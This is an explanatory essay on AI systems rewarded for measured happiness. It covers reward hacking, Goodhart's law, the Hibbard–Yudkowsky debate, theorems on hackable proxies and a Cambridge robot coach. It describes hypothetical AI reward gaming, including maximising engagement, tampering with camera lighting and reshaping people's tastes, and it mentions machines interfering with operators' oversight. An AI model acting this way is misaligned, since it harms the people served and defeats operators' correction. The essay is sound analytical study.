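# AI systems that learn to raise measured wellbeing: human oversight and the risk of optimising engagement instead

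## How a system rewarded for happiness can learn to maximise engagement

Many AI systems make choices for people and learn from the results. Recommender systems choose which posts or videos each user sees on social media and video sites, health apps choose when to send reminders, and chatbots choose how to reply. Some developers have tried to train such systems to make people happier. The system tries different activities, posts or replies and learns to favour those after which people appear to do better.

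The system receives only a proxy for wellbeing, which is how well a person's life is going over time. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, such as a smile, a star rating, minutes spent or a return visit. Several of the most convenient proxies measure engagement, the observable use of a system. A system that becomes very good at raising such a number can hold someone's attention for hours without doing that person any good. Much then depends on the operator, the person or organisation that sets the system's goal, watches its behaviour and can change or stop it. Human oversight here means people's ability to see what a system does, judge it against its real purpose, and correct or stop it.

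Researchers are already developing such systems for older people. *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a care platform with a layer of sensors, two layers that process the data and gather knowledge from it, and a "smart assistant" on top. It concludes that end-to-end systems could assess a person's wellbeing and recommend a suitable recreational activity. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) present a far more general version of the idea. They expect future AI agents to learn mainly from the measured consequences of their own actions. Their list of possible training signals includes measures of both happiness ("pleasure/pain") and engagement (likes and visits), as well as exam results and health metrics.

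### The learning loop

These systems learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and comes to prefer the actions that scored well. For example, the system might suggest a walk. A sensor, form or log then records something about the person's response, and a formula the operator chose converts that record into a single number, the reward. The system revises its estimate of how much reward that action brings and uses its revised estimates to choose the next action.

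The operator's purpose enters this loop only through the reward formula. Nothing later in the loop compares the reward with the person's wellbeing, so an error in the formula goes uncorrected, and thousands of repetitions make the system better at raising whatever the formula counts. The system can learn to exploit attention or habit without a concept of either, once it has tried an action that held someone's attention and received a high reward for it.

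### What a camera, a rating and a usage log can register

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), guidance for national statistics offices, divides happiness into affect (a person's feelings at a particular time), life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life or some part of it), and eudaimonia (the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things). Momentary pleasure is a form of affect. Life satisfaction is a life evaluation, which the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) measure on a scale from 0 to 10 with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Flourishing is broader than both. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) uses six domains proposed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Happiness and life satisfaction together make up one domain, and the others are physical and mental health, a sense of purpose,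 good character, relationships, and freedom from money worries. A person can do well in some domains and badly in others.

Pleasure and longer-term wellbeing can also move in opposite directions. In *Position*, which calls for language models to be trained for long-term wellbeing, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a woman in labour who is in great pain but extremely happy, and a person who enjoys scrolling and snacking while knowing that neither is good for them.

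The facial expressions a camera records are weak evidence even of momentary feeling. People also smile when they are sad or to be polite, as *No smile like another* (2014) points out. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and recount occasions on which they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive sign of only eight. Nine others had facial signs that did not significantly involve smiling, such as a turn of the head for interest, and five, including admiration, had no specific facial sign. The participants were between 18 and 34, so the exact figures may not apply to old people. But a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites, also suggests that faces are weak evidence of feeling.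 Across six emotions, it found an average correlation of 0.31 between the expected facial expression and a measure of the emotion itself, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

Calm was not among the 22 emotions because it lasts longer than emotions typically do. When a survey has room to ask about only four feelings, the OECD recommends calm, happiness, worry and sadness. The OECD's question about smiling or laughing comes last of nine. A system that counts smiles would score a calm, contented afternoon close to zero.

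What a rating measures depends on what is asked and when. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation records how the conversation felt. The life-satisfaction question covers more of a person's life, but passing moods hardly affect the answer, so an operator cannot use it to judge which of two activities was better on a given day. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations that matched what people actually wanted with recommendations that matched what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they did not feel better off for it and thought their time was less well spent. An operator who trained a system on answers to "Did you enjoy this?" would therefore get a different system from one who trained it on answers to "Was this time well spent?"

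A usage log records clicks, minutes and return visits. It does not directly measure any of the three kinds of happiness, and inferring them from behaviour is unreliable because people can be driven to seek an experience again without enjoying it, and vice versa. Keeping the log for longer does not solve this problem, since a year of return visits is still a measure of use. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, describe how recommender systems moved from pursuing clicks to pursuing "long-term value", which platforms then mostly defined as retention or sustained engagement. Usage data still has some value. In the experiment on ideal preferences, people were also less inclined to return to the service that had merely given them what they wanted. Use therefore sometimes follows benefit, but the log alone cannot show when it does.

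### A care-home assistant

In an example with invented numbers, a care home installs an assistant that suggests one activity to each resident every afternoon. The operator rewards the assistant for each minute that a camera records the resident smiling. A 20-minute walk produces 8 minutes of smiling, and a 60-minute tablet game produces 12. A careful interview the next day would show that the walk raised the resident's wellbeing by 3 points and the game lowered it by 1. Nobody conducts the interview, so the assistant's only feedback is the number of minutes the resident smiled.

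Suppose the assistant starts with an estimate of zero for each activity and, after every session, moves its estimate halfway towards the reward it received. One walk brings the estimate for walks to 4, and one game brings the estimate for games to 6. The assistant now favours the game, whose estimate climbs to 9, then 10.5, and on towards 12. An occasional walk, tried for comparison, raises the estimate for walks only towards 8. Within a couple of weeks the resident spends nearly every afternoon on the tablet and loses a point each time, when a walk would have added three.

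The walk produces more smiling per minute than the game, at 0.4 minutes against 0.2, but the game produces more smiling in total because it lasts three times as long. Total smiling equals the rate of smiling multiplied by the length of the session, and the length of the session is engagement. The operator never asked for engagement, but it was a factor in the reward and the easiest one to raise.

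### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it becomes a target. This can happen even to a proxy that was reasonable at first. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a high proxy reward accompanies real quality early in training. The relation breaks down later, when the system starts to behave in ways for which nobody had checked the proxy.

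The care home can show this too. Suppose that before the assistant arrived, residents spent half their afternoons on walks and the other half at bingo, which bored them and produced 1 minute of smiling and a 2-point loss of wellbeing. A study of that routine would have correctly found that more smiling went with more wellbeing. When the assistant starts to replace bingo with walks, both numbers rise. It then discovers the game, and smiling rises again, from 8 minutes to 12, while wellbeing drops from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 1.

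The link can fail in more than one way. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites four variants of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In the regressional variant, the proxy contains noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. In the extremal variant, a relation that held in the ordinary range fails outside it, as in the tablet game. In the causal variant, smiles are a result of wellbeing and not a source of it, so producing them some other way does not add wellbeing. In the adversarial variant, someone deliberately manipulates the measure, as when a games company adds a jingle because it makes people smile at cameras.

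In such cases the system is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward stood for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective would. Counting smiles is misspecified in this sense because it ranks the game above the walk, although the walk is better for wellbeing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, sets a stricter test. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy correlates with the true objective under some existing behaviour, but a system that maximises the proxy does worse by the true objective than that behaviour did. The old routine of walks and bingo raised residents' wellbeing by half a point per afternoon on average, while the smile-maximising assistant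 lowers it by a point. Counting smiles is therefore hackable, even though it was a fair guide until a system maximised it.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) distinguishes pursuing a poor proxy from reward tampering, in which the system interferes with the reward mechanism itself. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. Manokara and colleagues warn that facial-coding software is prone to mistaking shadows for muscle movements. If the care-home assistant also controlled the lamps, it could learn by trial and error to set the lighting to a level at which the camera counts more smiles on the same faces.

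### Two repairs

An operator might correct for session length by rewarding minutes of smiling per minute of session. That correctly ranks the game last. But suppose the assistant can also tell a two-minute joke, which produces 1.5 minutes of smiling and has no lasting effect. The joke scores 0.75 and the walk 0.4, so the assistant learns to tell jokes. If nothing prevents it from telling one after another, it can fill an hour with 45 minutes of smiling and leave the resident no better off.

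In the other repair, the operator has someone measure the change in wellbeing the next day, which the camera cannot see. The operator multiplies this change by a weight *k* and adds it to the minutes of smiling. The reward is then 8 + 3*k* for the walk and 12 − *k* for the game, so the walk has the higher reward when *k* is greater than 1.

| Activity | Length (min) | Smiling (min) | Change in wellbeing | Smiling per minute | Combined reward, *k* = 2 |
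|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 20 | 8 | +3 | 0.40 | 14 |
| Tablet game | 60 | 12 | −1 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Joke | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

With a weight of 2, the walk ranks first, but the game still scores far above the joke, so on a rainy afternoon when a walk isn't possible, the assistant goes back to the harmful game. The harmless joke overtakes the game only when *k* exceeds 10.5. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification of faulty rewards that fits this case. Counting smiles instead of wellbeing is an ontological error, ending the count when the session ends is an error of scope, and setting *k* too low is misweighting. Data can reveal the first two errors, but setting the weight also requires somebody to decide how many minutes of smiling a point of wellbeing is worth.

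Measurement is the larger difficulty. Next-day questions suit feelings well, since the OECD recommends asking about them within 24 hours. But it also says the answers should come only from the person concerned, which is a real obstacle in a home where some residents have dementia. And the OECD's questions about yesterday's feelings are meant for surveys of at least 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. For a single resident, day-to-day variation can hide a real difference between activities. If next-day scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 points for reasons unconnected with the activity (another invented figure), the 4-point difference between walk and game reaches twice its standard error only after 18 scores for each, or 36 afternoons, while the system receives a smile count every day. Pooling the scores of many residents would shorten the wait,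 but it would treat people who differ as if they were alike.

Anderson and colleagues describe the same imbalance in language models as a credit-assignment problem, in which the outcomes that matter arrive late and are noisy, so training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Denton and colleagues add that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to any particular behaviour of the system because so much else affects people's lives. Anderson and colleagues also consider the easier option of training a model to predict the eventual outcome from the early part of a conversation and using its prediction as the reward, though this would be another proxy. Critics object that follow-up data on long-term outcomes would be too noisy to train on and too intrusive to collect. Anderson and colleagues grant that collecting and using such data is difficult, but reply that the present alternative is training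 on engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits.

Silver and Sutton propose a two-level fix. Signals from the environment make up the reward, and the user's reported satisfaction adjusts how the formula combines them, so that a small amount of human feedback can "identify and correct any misalignment". Steven Byrnes criticises the plan in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In the care home, whether the proposal works depends on when residents are asked how satisfied they are. If they are asked as the game ends, they may well rate it highly, and the correction would then reinforce the error. Asking a day later would have roughly the same effect as *k*.

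### Where an operator can step in

In *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (Partnership on AI, 2020), Jonathan Stray responds to worries about runaway optimisation by saying that humans always supervise today's systems and are free to change the objective. They do have that freedom, but using it well is harder because each kind of intervention requires the operator to notice something different.

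The operator's earliest opportunity to spot a flaw is when choosing the reward, before the flaw has produced any data. Listing every activity the assistant could suggest and asking which would score highest would have exposed the problem with the smile count. The list has to include things that residents do not yet do, since the old routine of walks and bingo gave no hint of the problem. Stray thinks this is also the stage when it matters most that the people affected have a say. Some researchers would have the system help guard against a flawed reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes inverse reward design, in which the system treats the reward it received as evidence of what the designer intended in the original setting. An assistant built that way would have reason to doubt its reward when it first encountered a tablet, because the designer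 had written the formula with walks in mind.

An operator can also forbid actions, but must then know which feature of the action does the damage. If only the tablet game is banned, the assistant can switch to another long activity, perhaps an hour of cartoons. A 20-minute limit on all sessions addresses the underlying problem, which is their length. If the smiles are spread evenly through the game, it now yields 4 minutes of them, and the walk scores higher with 8.

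Collecting a second measure helps only if someone compares it with the reward. Average smiling in the care home rises from 4.5 minutes an afternoon under the old routine to 12 under the assistant, and an operator who saw only that figure would report a success. Next-day interviews with even a sample of residents would show wellbeing falling over the same weeks. There is a case for keeping such interviews out of the reward, because once the system trains on them they become a target too, and the operator loses the one measure the system was not trained to raise. Stray accepts that any measure may be useful only for a time for this reason, and wants operators to keep re-examining the one they have.

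A reviewer can check the assistant's behaviour from a record of its suggestions, without measuring wellbeing. The reviewer must look for patterns, because no single suggestion looks wrong. An hour with a tablet is ordinary on one afternoon, but not on thirty in a row. Anderson and colleagues similarly criticise tests that examine chatbots one conversation at a time. They ask developers to rerun the same evaluations after every major update and to watch for slow changes, such as users depending more on the assistant for ordinary decisions.

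If the review succeeds and the operator switches to the combined reward with *k* = 2, the assistant's behaviour may still not change. Its estimate for the game falls from 12 towards the new value of 10. Its estimate for the walk is still 8, left over from the old reward, so an assistant that always picks the highest estimate will never choose the walk, even though it would now earn 14. A single trial would raise the walk's estimate to 11, enough for the assistant to prefer it. The operator therefore has to make sure that the system still experiments, or erase what it has learned, and in either case check its behaviour again some weeks later.

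Stopping the system requires the least technical insight but often the most evidence, because the operator must be confident that the residents are worse off and that the assistant is the cause. The operator also needs to know what will replace the assistant. In this care home, a shutdown would bring back the walks and the bingo, with an average gain of half a point an afternoon, which is better than the tablet but much worse than a daily walk.

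## Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed rewarding machines far more intelligent than people for human happiness. He expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and much more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He doubted that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, would keep people safe. He preferred to shape the machines' goals because rules are ambiguous and he worried that a machine would act like a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

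In Hibbard's design, relatively simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers then hard-wire what these machines have learned into more intelligent machines as their reward, which rises when people are happy and falls when they are unhappy. The care-home assistant's smile count is a crude version of this reward, and researchers have since built a robot coach whose reward includes facial expression. Hibbard's machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and those predictions would count towards the reward.

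### Later refinements

Hibbard saw from the start that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 8, 7 and 1 out of 10, their average is 5.3. It rises to 7.5 if the third person dies and drops out of the count. His model was a mother, who values each child and attends to the one who needs it most. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he added two rules to this effect: unhappiness should weigh more than happiness, and the dead should stay in the count at the lowest possible score. Counting the third person at 0 after death would lower the average to 5. The second rule does not protect someone already at the bottom of the scale with no prospect of improvement, but Hibbard hoped a superintelligence would leave nobody in that state.

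One suggestion in the 2001 column comes close to rewarding engagement. Love usually includes a wish to be with the loved one, and Hibbard thought it could be dangerous to give machines that wish, since people sometimes want to be alone. He suggested instead rewarding the machines when people want to be with them, so that the machines would try to attract company without forcing themselves on anyone. But a machine could also earn this reward by being hard to stop using.

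From 2004 Hibbard also stressed long-term happiness. Reinforcement learning uses a discount rate, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. He wanted it set so that machines would not give people immediate pleasure that made them unhappy later. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, made life satisfaction the target, citing Viktor Frankl's view that people who strive for immediate pleasure do not find happiness. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, proposed that society require any mind much more intelligent than a normal human to value the long-term life satisfaction of all others. He thought democratic politics should settle the details.

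Life satisfaction is a better target than smiles, and planning further ahead would help in the care home, where the harm appears the next day. But the discount rate only determines how far ahead a machine plans. If the reward still counts smiles, a machine with a longer horizon will try to produce smiles over more years.

### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence criticised the proposal on a mailing list in May 2003. He argued that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could get its reward from a euphoric drug or from quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that it would appear to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent machine would learn what happiness depends on, such as family, freedom and friends. He compared this to the way a baby's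 simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

He explained the reasoning behind this image in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008). The essay retells a story about a neural network built to spot camouflaged tanks, though he could not find the story's source and it may be untrue. Researchers trained the network on 50 photos with tanks and 50 without, and it then sorted 100 new photos correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise clouds, which fitted all the examples as well as tanks did, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

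A set of examples usually fits an enormous number of concepts. There are 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and 65,536 ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels ten of the images, 64 divisions still fit every label. For the images of 256 by 256 pixels in Yudkowsky's essay, no realistic number of labels would come close to narrowing the divisions to one. How a system classifies a new image therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts to others, which may not match what its designers had in mind.

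A training set for happiness might contain smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smiley faces, because nobody can make them yet. A concept of "smile" that includes such faces would therefore perform as well in training as one that excludes them. The difference would matter only once a machine could manufacture these faces, which would probably take far fewer resources to produce in bulk than happy people.

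### Telling a smiley from a smile

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was more accurate than any person and would not be fooled by a picture of a smiley face. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they describe a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human one.

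In the 2001 design, however, these abilities belong to different parts of the system. Relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and a far more intelligent machine chooses the actions. A highly intelligent planner could therefore depend on a crude recogniser, and its intelligence would not improve the recogniser, because engineers have hard-wired it. By 2006 Hibbard had abandoned hard-wiring. In his 2004 design, one set of learning processes keeps relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognises.

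Yudkowsky (2006) granted in reply that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile. It could do this using only information about the two things, but deciding which should count as happiness also requires information about what the designers wanted, which greater intelligence does not automatically provide. Even a machine that worked out what its designers wanted would not necessarily pursue it, because its reward depends on what the formula counts as happiness. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design had the same flaw, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as human agreement.

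Hibbard answered three days later that people largely agree about how to classify things, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn this consensus. Nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human. This answer is good for cases on which people already agree, but less helpful for new ones. *Magical Categories* mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was publicly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because that question had never arisen.

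Yudkowsky also argued that recognising smiles perfectly would not be enough. The machine could produce smiles only by pleasing people while it was weak, but could wire their faces into a permanent smile once it became powerful.

### The error Hibbard accepted

In a September 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard admitted to a different mistake. A machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify the people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard described this as a case of a general problem that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had identified in reinforcement learning, and called the smiley-face argument "moot".

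A perfect happiness detector would give no reward for pictures of smiles or faces wired to smile, because neither is happiness. But it would correctly detect satisfaction in people who have become content with very little. Satisfaction depends on what people want as well as what they have, so a machine can raise it by changing either.

For example, a resident might rate a life of walks and visitors at 8 and a life alone with the tablet at 3. If the assistant could change the resident's tastes so that they rated the tablet life at 10, it would receive more reward than by arranging walks and visitors. All of these ratings would be sincere. Enough afternoons with the tablet might change the resident's tastes without drugs or surgery.

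In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a conference paper from the same year, Hibbard proposed judging every possible future by the values people hold now. Today's resident rates the tablet life at 3, so the assistant would gain nothing by changing the resident's tastes. The design uses two systems. The first observes people and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person's values, but does not act. The second then acts, scoring each possible future by letting the model of each present person explore it and rate it from 0 to 1. It counts only people who exist when it starts, so it has no reason to create new people who are easier to please.

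The scoring also gives priority to the least satisfied people, because a gain in a person's rating adds less to the machine's score when that rating is already high. If the score were the square root of the rating, for instance, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 would count more than twice as much as raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9.

Hibbard remained confident that machines could learn values. He pointed out that translation software that learned from large samples of real language had become more accurate than software that followed linguists' rules. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he called a more doubtful view "overly pessimistic".

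Hibbard thought the second system should relearn people's values periodically, because people also change for good reasons and babies are born. But each update would also include any changes the machine had caused in people's values since the last one. Hibbard acknowledged that updating could be risky and that he could not prove the design free of unintended behaviour. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning against using AI to engineer people's preferences. He left open how people today would rate futures in which their own values had changed.

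### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In 2006 Hibbard asked Yudkowsky for a general demonstration instead of specific examples. Two later papers contain general results, though on narrower questions than the one Hibbard and Yudkowsky were debating.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and the true reward hackable if the two rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the rewards are not hackable, a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

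They proved that when a system can choose any policy, this guarantee holds only when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

The care-home assistant shows why such a guarantee is hard to obtain. With a weight of *k* = 12 on next-day wellbeing, its combined reward is 44 for a walk, 1.5 for a joke and 0 for the tablet game. This order is correct, since their effects on wellbeing are +3, 0 and −1. But suppose the assistant chooses by lottery, with a 10% chance of a walk and a 90% chance of the game. The lottery earns an average reward of 4.4, more than the joke, but it lowers the resident's wellbeing by an average of 0.6 points, while the joke leaves it unchanged.

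The reward ranks the outcomes correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong. In wellbeing, the joke is 25% of the way from the game to the walk, but in reward it is only 3.4% of the way. A machine maximising expected reward would therefore wrongly choose a lottery between the walk and the game over the joke whenever the chance of the walk is between 3.4% and 25%. Raising *k* to 100 narrows this range to 22.6–25%, but no value of *k* eliminates it.

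For a happiness reward, this means that if a count of smiles ranks even one pair of policies differently from wellbeing, some change of policy would raise the count and lower wellbeing. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not remove the problem. The theorem does not imply that a system will find such a change, or that the change will do much harm. With *k* = 12, an assistant that fully maximised its reward would suggest a walk every day, which is also best for the resident. With *k* = 100, even the worst misranking lowers wellbeing by only about a tenth of a point.

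Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The reward with *k* = 12 passes the less strict test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* because a daily walk is better for the resident than the old routine of walks and bingo.

Operators have a wider choice of proxies if they limit the system to a fixed list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite list has at least one useful proxy that is unhackable without reproducing the true ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a minor condition, missing from the original theorem, that excludes lists whose policies vary along only one dimension. If the assistant must choose one activity and stick to it, a reward of 1 for the walk and 0 for the other two is such a proxy. It never ranks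 a worse activity above a better one, but it gives the harmless joke and the harmful game the same reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or limiting how hard the system optimises. They also advise developers to train with learned rewards only in a controlled setting, and to check the resulting policy before deployment.

The theorem takes the true reward as given, so it does not protect against the error Hibbard identified in 2012. If an operator defines the true reward as satisfaction, however it is produced, a perfect detector of satisfaction matches that reward exactly and is unhackable, but a machine could still maximise the reward by altering people.

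### When a reward leaves out part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much damage an incomplete reward can do. In its model, people value several attributes and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited. The machine's reward depends on only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps raising that reward as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level.

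Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that people's wellbeing can fall below any given level. This result requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for example, if each attribute brings less and less benefit relative to its cost as it increases. It also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The value to people is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. As an invented illustration, suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and wellbeing start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. If the operator rewards only revenue and engagement quality, the total at first rises, reaching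 20 when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, below its starting point, with the two rewarded attributes at about 7.1 each and the others at zero.

A reward for pleasure that omits friendship fits this model if the two compete for time, because an assistant could fill the day with pleasant activities and leave no time for friends. The model fits less well when something the reward omits improves along with what it measures, as when a walk makes a resident both healthier and happier. The result also does not show how soon the harm begins, so a weak machine, or one that its operator stops in time, might do only good. The model holds people's values fixed, so it again leaves out a machine that changes them.

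One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to require the machine to leave unchanged every attribute that its reward omits. Any increase in a suitably designed reward is then a real gain, but the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown, so it is difficult to prevent effects on them.

The other remedy is human oversight, in which the operator inspects the world at regular intervals and keeps the reward, replaces it or switches the machine off. If the machine might destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in reward, the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately. If it does not waste resources in this way, the operator can secure steady improvement by rewarding whichever attributes currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the example, that means rewarding revenue and engagement quality at first and stopping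 when all four attributes reach 5.

For this to work, the machine must not change the world faster than the operator can respond, or interfere with the operator's ability to adjust its reward. The operator in the model can also see the full state of the world at each inspection, including community wellbeing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community wellbeing as "extremely challenging to measure", and they give difficulty of measurement as one reason for leaving something out of a reward.

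## A robot coach rewarded for facial expression and talking time

Hibbard's machines were hypothetical, but researchers at the University of Cambridge have built a robot coach that learns from people's faces and speech. *VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) describes a child-like robot, 90 cm tall, that leads exercises in positive psychology, which encourages people to focus on the good things in their lives. In a gratitude session, the robot asks the person to name something they felt grateful for in the past week. After each answer, it either summarises it, asks a follow-up question or asks for another example. The robot learns only which of these steps to take. ChatGPT writes the sentences, using a fixed instruction for each step.

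### How the robot learned

The reward after each answer is the person's facial valence plus their speech duration. Facial valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an expression looks. A program called FaceChannel estimates it from the camera image on a scale from −1 to 1. VITA uses the difference from the person's own baseline, so people with naturally solemn faces do not score lower. This approach comes from *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*, a study of a robot waiter.

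Speech duration is how long the person talked. The researchers normalised it too, but do not give the calculation. They included it because they had seen a human coach choose the next step according to how much the person had shared.

The robot's first training data also came from recordings of that coach. Five researchers from the Cambridge laboratory did the exercises with the coach, which produced 5.5 hours of video and 748 samples. The team used this data to train a neural network to estimate how much reward each step would eventually bring in a given situation. Eleven numbers describe each situation, including the current exercise, how long the person has spoken and which steps came before.

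Each new participant then got a separate copy of the network, which kept learning from that person's reactions. Each person had four sessions of eight turns, so each copy had only about 32 new choices to learn from.

### Why talking time dominates the reward

Suppose one employee cheerfully describes a holiday. Her expression is 0.5 above her baseline and she talks for 6 units longer than usual (the units are invented), so the reward is 6.5. Another employee haltingly works out why losing a job still hurts. His expression is 0.5 below his baseline and he talks for 3 units less than usual, so the reward is −3.5. Talking time accounts for 9 of the 10 points between them. He may have gained far more from the conversation, but the formula doesn't measure that.

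The published figures suggest that the real reward was similarly lopsided towards speech duration. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes an earlier robot whose reward was a weighted sum of valence and engagement. VITA's formula has no weights, so each term's influence depends on how much it varies. Facial valence can differ from the baseline by at most 2 in either direction, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 2. The reward in the human coach's sessions had a standard deviation of 5.59. Because the standard deviation of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the two terms' standard deviations, speech duration must have had a standard deviation of at least 3.59. The same calculation for the later workplace sessions gives at least 5.94, about three times the maximum for facial valence.

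This assumes that the researchers added facial valence to the sum on FaceChannel's own scale. They cannot have rescaled both terms to a standard deviation of 1, because the total could not then have exceeded 2.

VITA's reward therefore mostly measured how long people talked, which is a form of engagement. A long, miserable answer could easily score higher than a short, happy one. The robot could not add turns to prolong a session, but it could favour the steps that drew longer answers.

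The facial-expression term in the reward is also unreliable. Gunes, who is VITA's senior author, and Churamani report in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) that standard face-reading models gave people who were concentrating on a task labels such as "surprise" and "negative valence". A coach that relied on such a model could lose reward for making someone think.

Jirak, Sciutti and colleagues (2022, *I am Only Happy When There is Light*) tested FaceChannel on videos of 14 people. They simulated a small camera movement that left the expressions recognisable to a human viewer. For some participants, the new valence readings barely agreed with the originals.

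### Four weeks in a workplace

The researchers first compared three versions of the robot in a laboratory pilot with four people. One version followed a script, another used the trained network without further learning, and the third adapted to each person. Every participant tried the script and one of the other two. The reward tended to rise with the adaptive version but showed no consistent trend with the fixed network. Participants preferred both the adaptive and fixed versions over the script, but none could compare those two directly, and the group was too small for statistical tests.

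The team then tested the adaptive version at Cambridge Consultants, a British technology company, where 17 employees each had a session of about ten minutes once a week for four weeks. The researchers had excluded eight other volunteers whose questionnaires suggested more than mild anxiety or depression. The study had no comparison group. The European Union has since banned most systems that infer emotions at work.

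The average reward was −2.80 in week 2, −3.16 in week 3 and −0.06 in week 4. Spitale and colleagues interpret the rise in week 4 as evidence that the robot had adapted to each person, and attribute the different pattern in week 1 to early experimentation. The statistical support is weak. Correcting for multiple comparisons lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and their test statistics of 2.42 and 2.47 would not be significant at that level in a two-sided test with any number of participants. The exercise also changed every week, so the reward may have risen in week 4 because that week's exercise gave people more to talk about.

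The researchers attribute the rise in reward to longer speech, but speech also lengthened in an earlier study at the same company, where the robots followed a script and learned nothing. In *Longitudinal Evolution of Coachees' Behavioural Responses to Interaction Ruptures*, Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2023) found that the median time employees spent talking more than doubled between the first week and the fourth. They thought that people had become more comfortable with the robot. VITA's reward could have risen for the same reason, even if its network had learned nothing.

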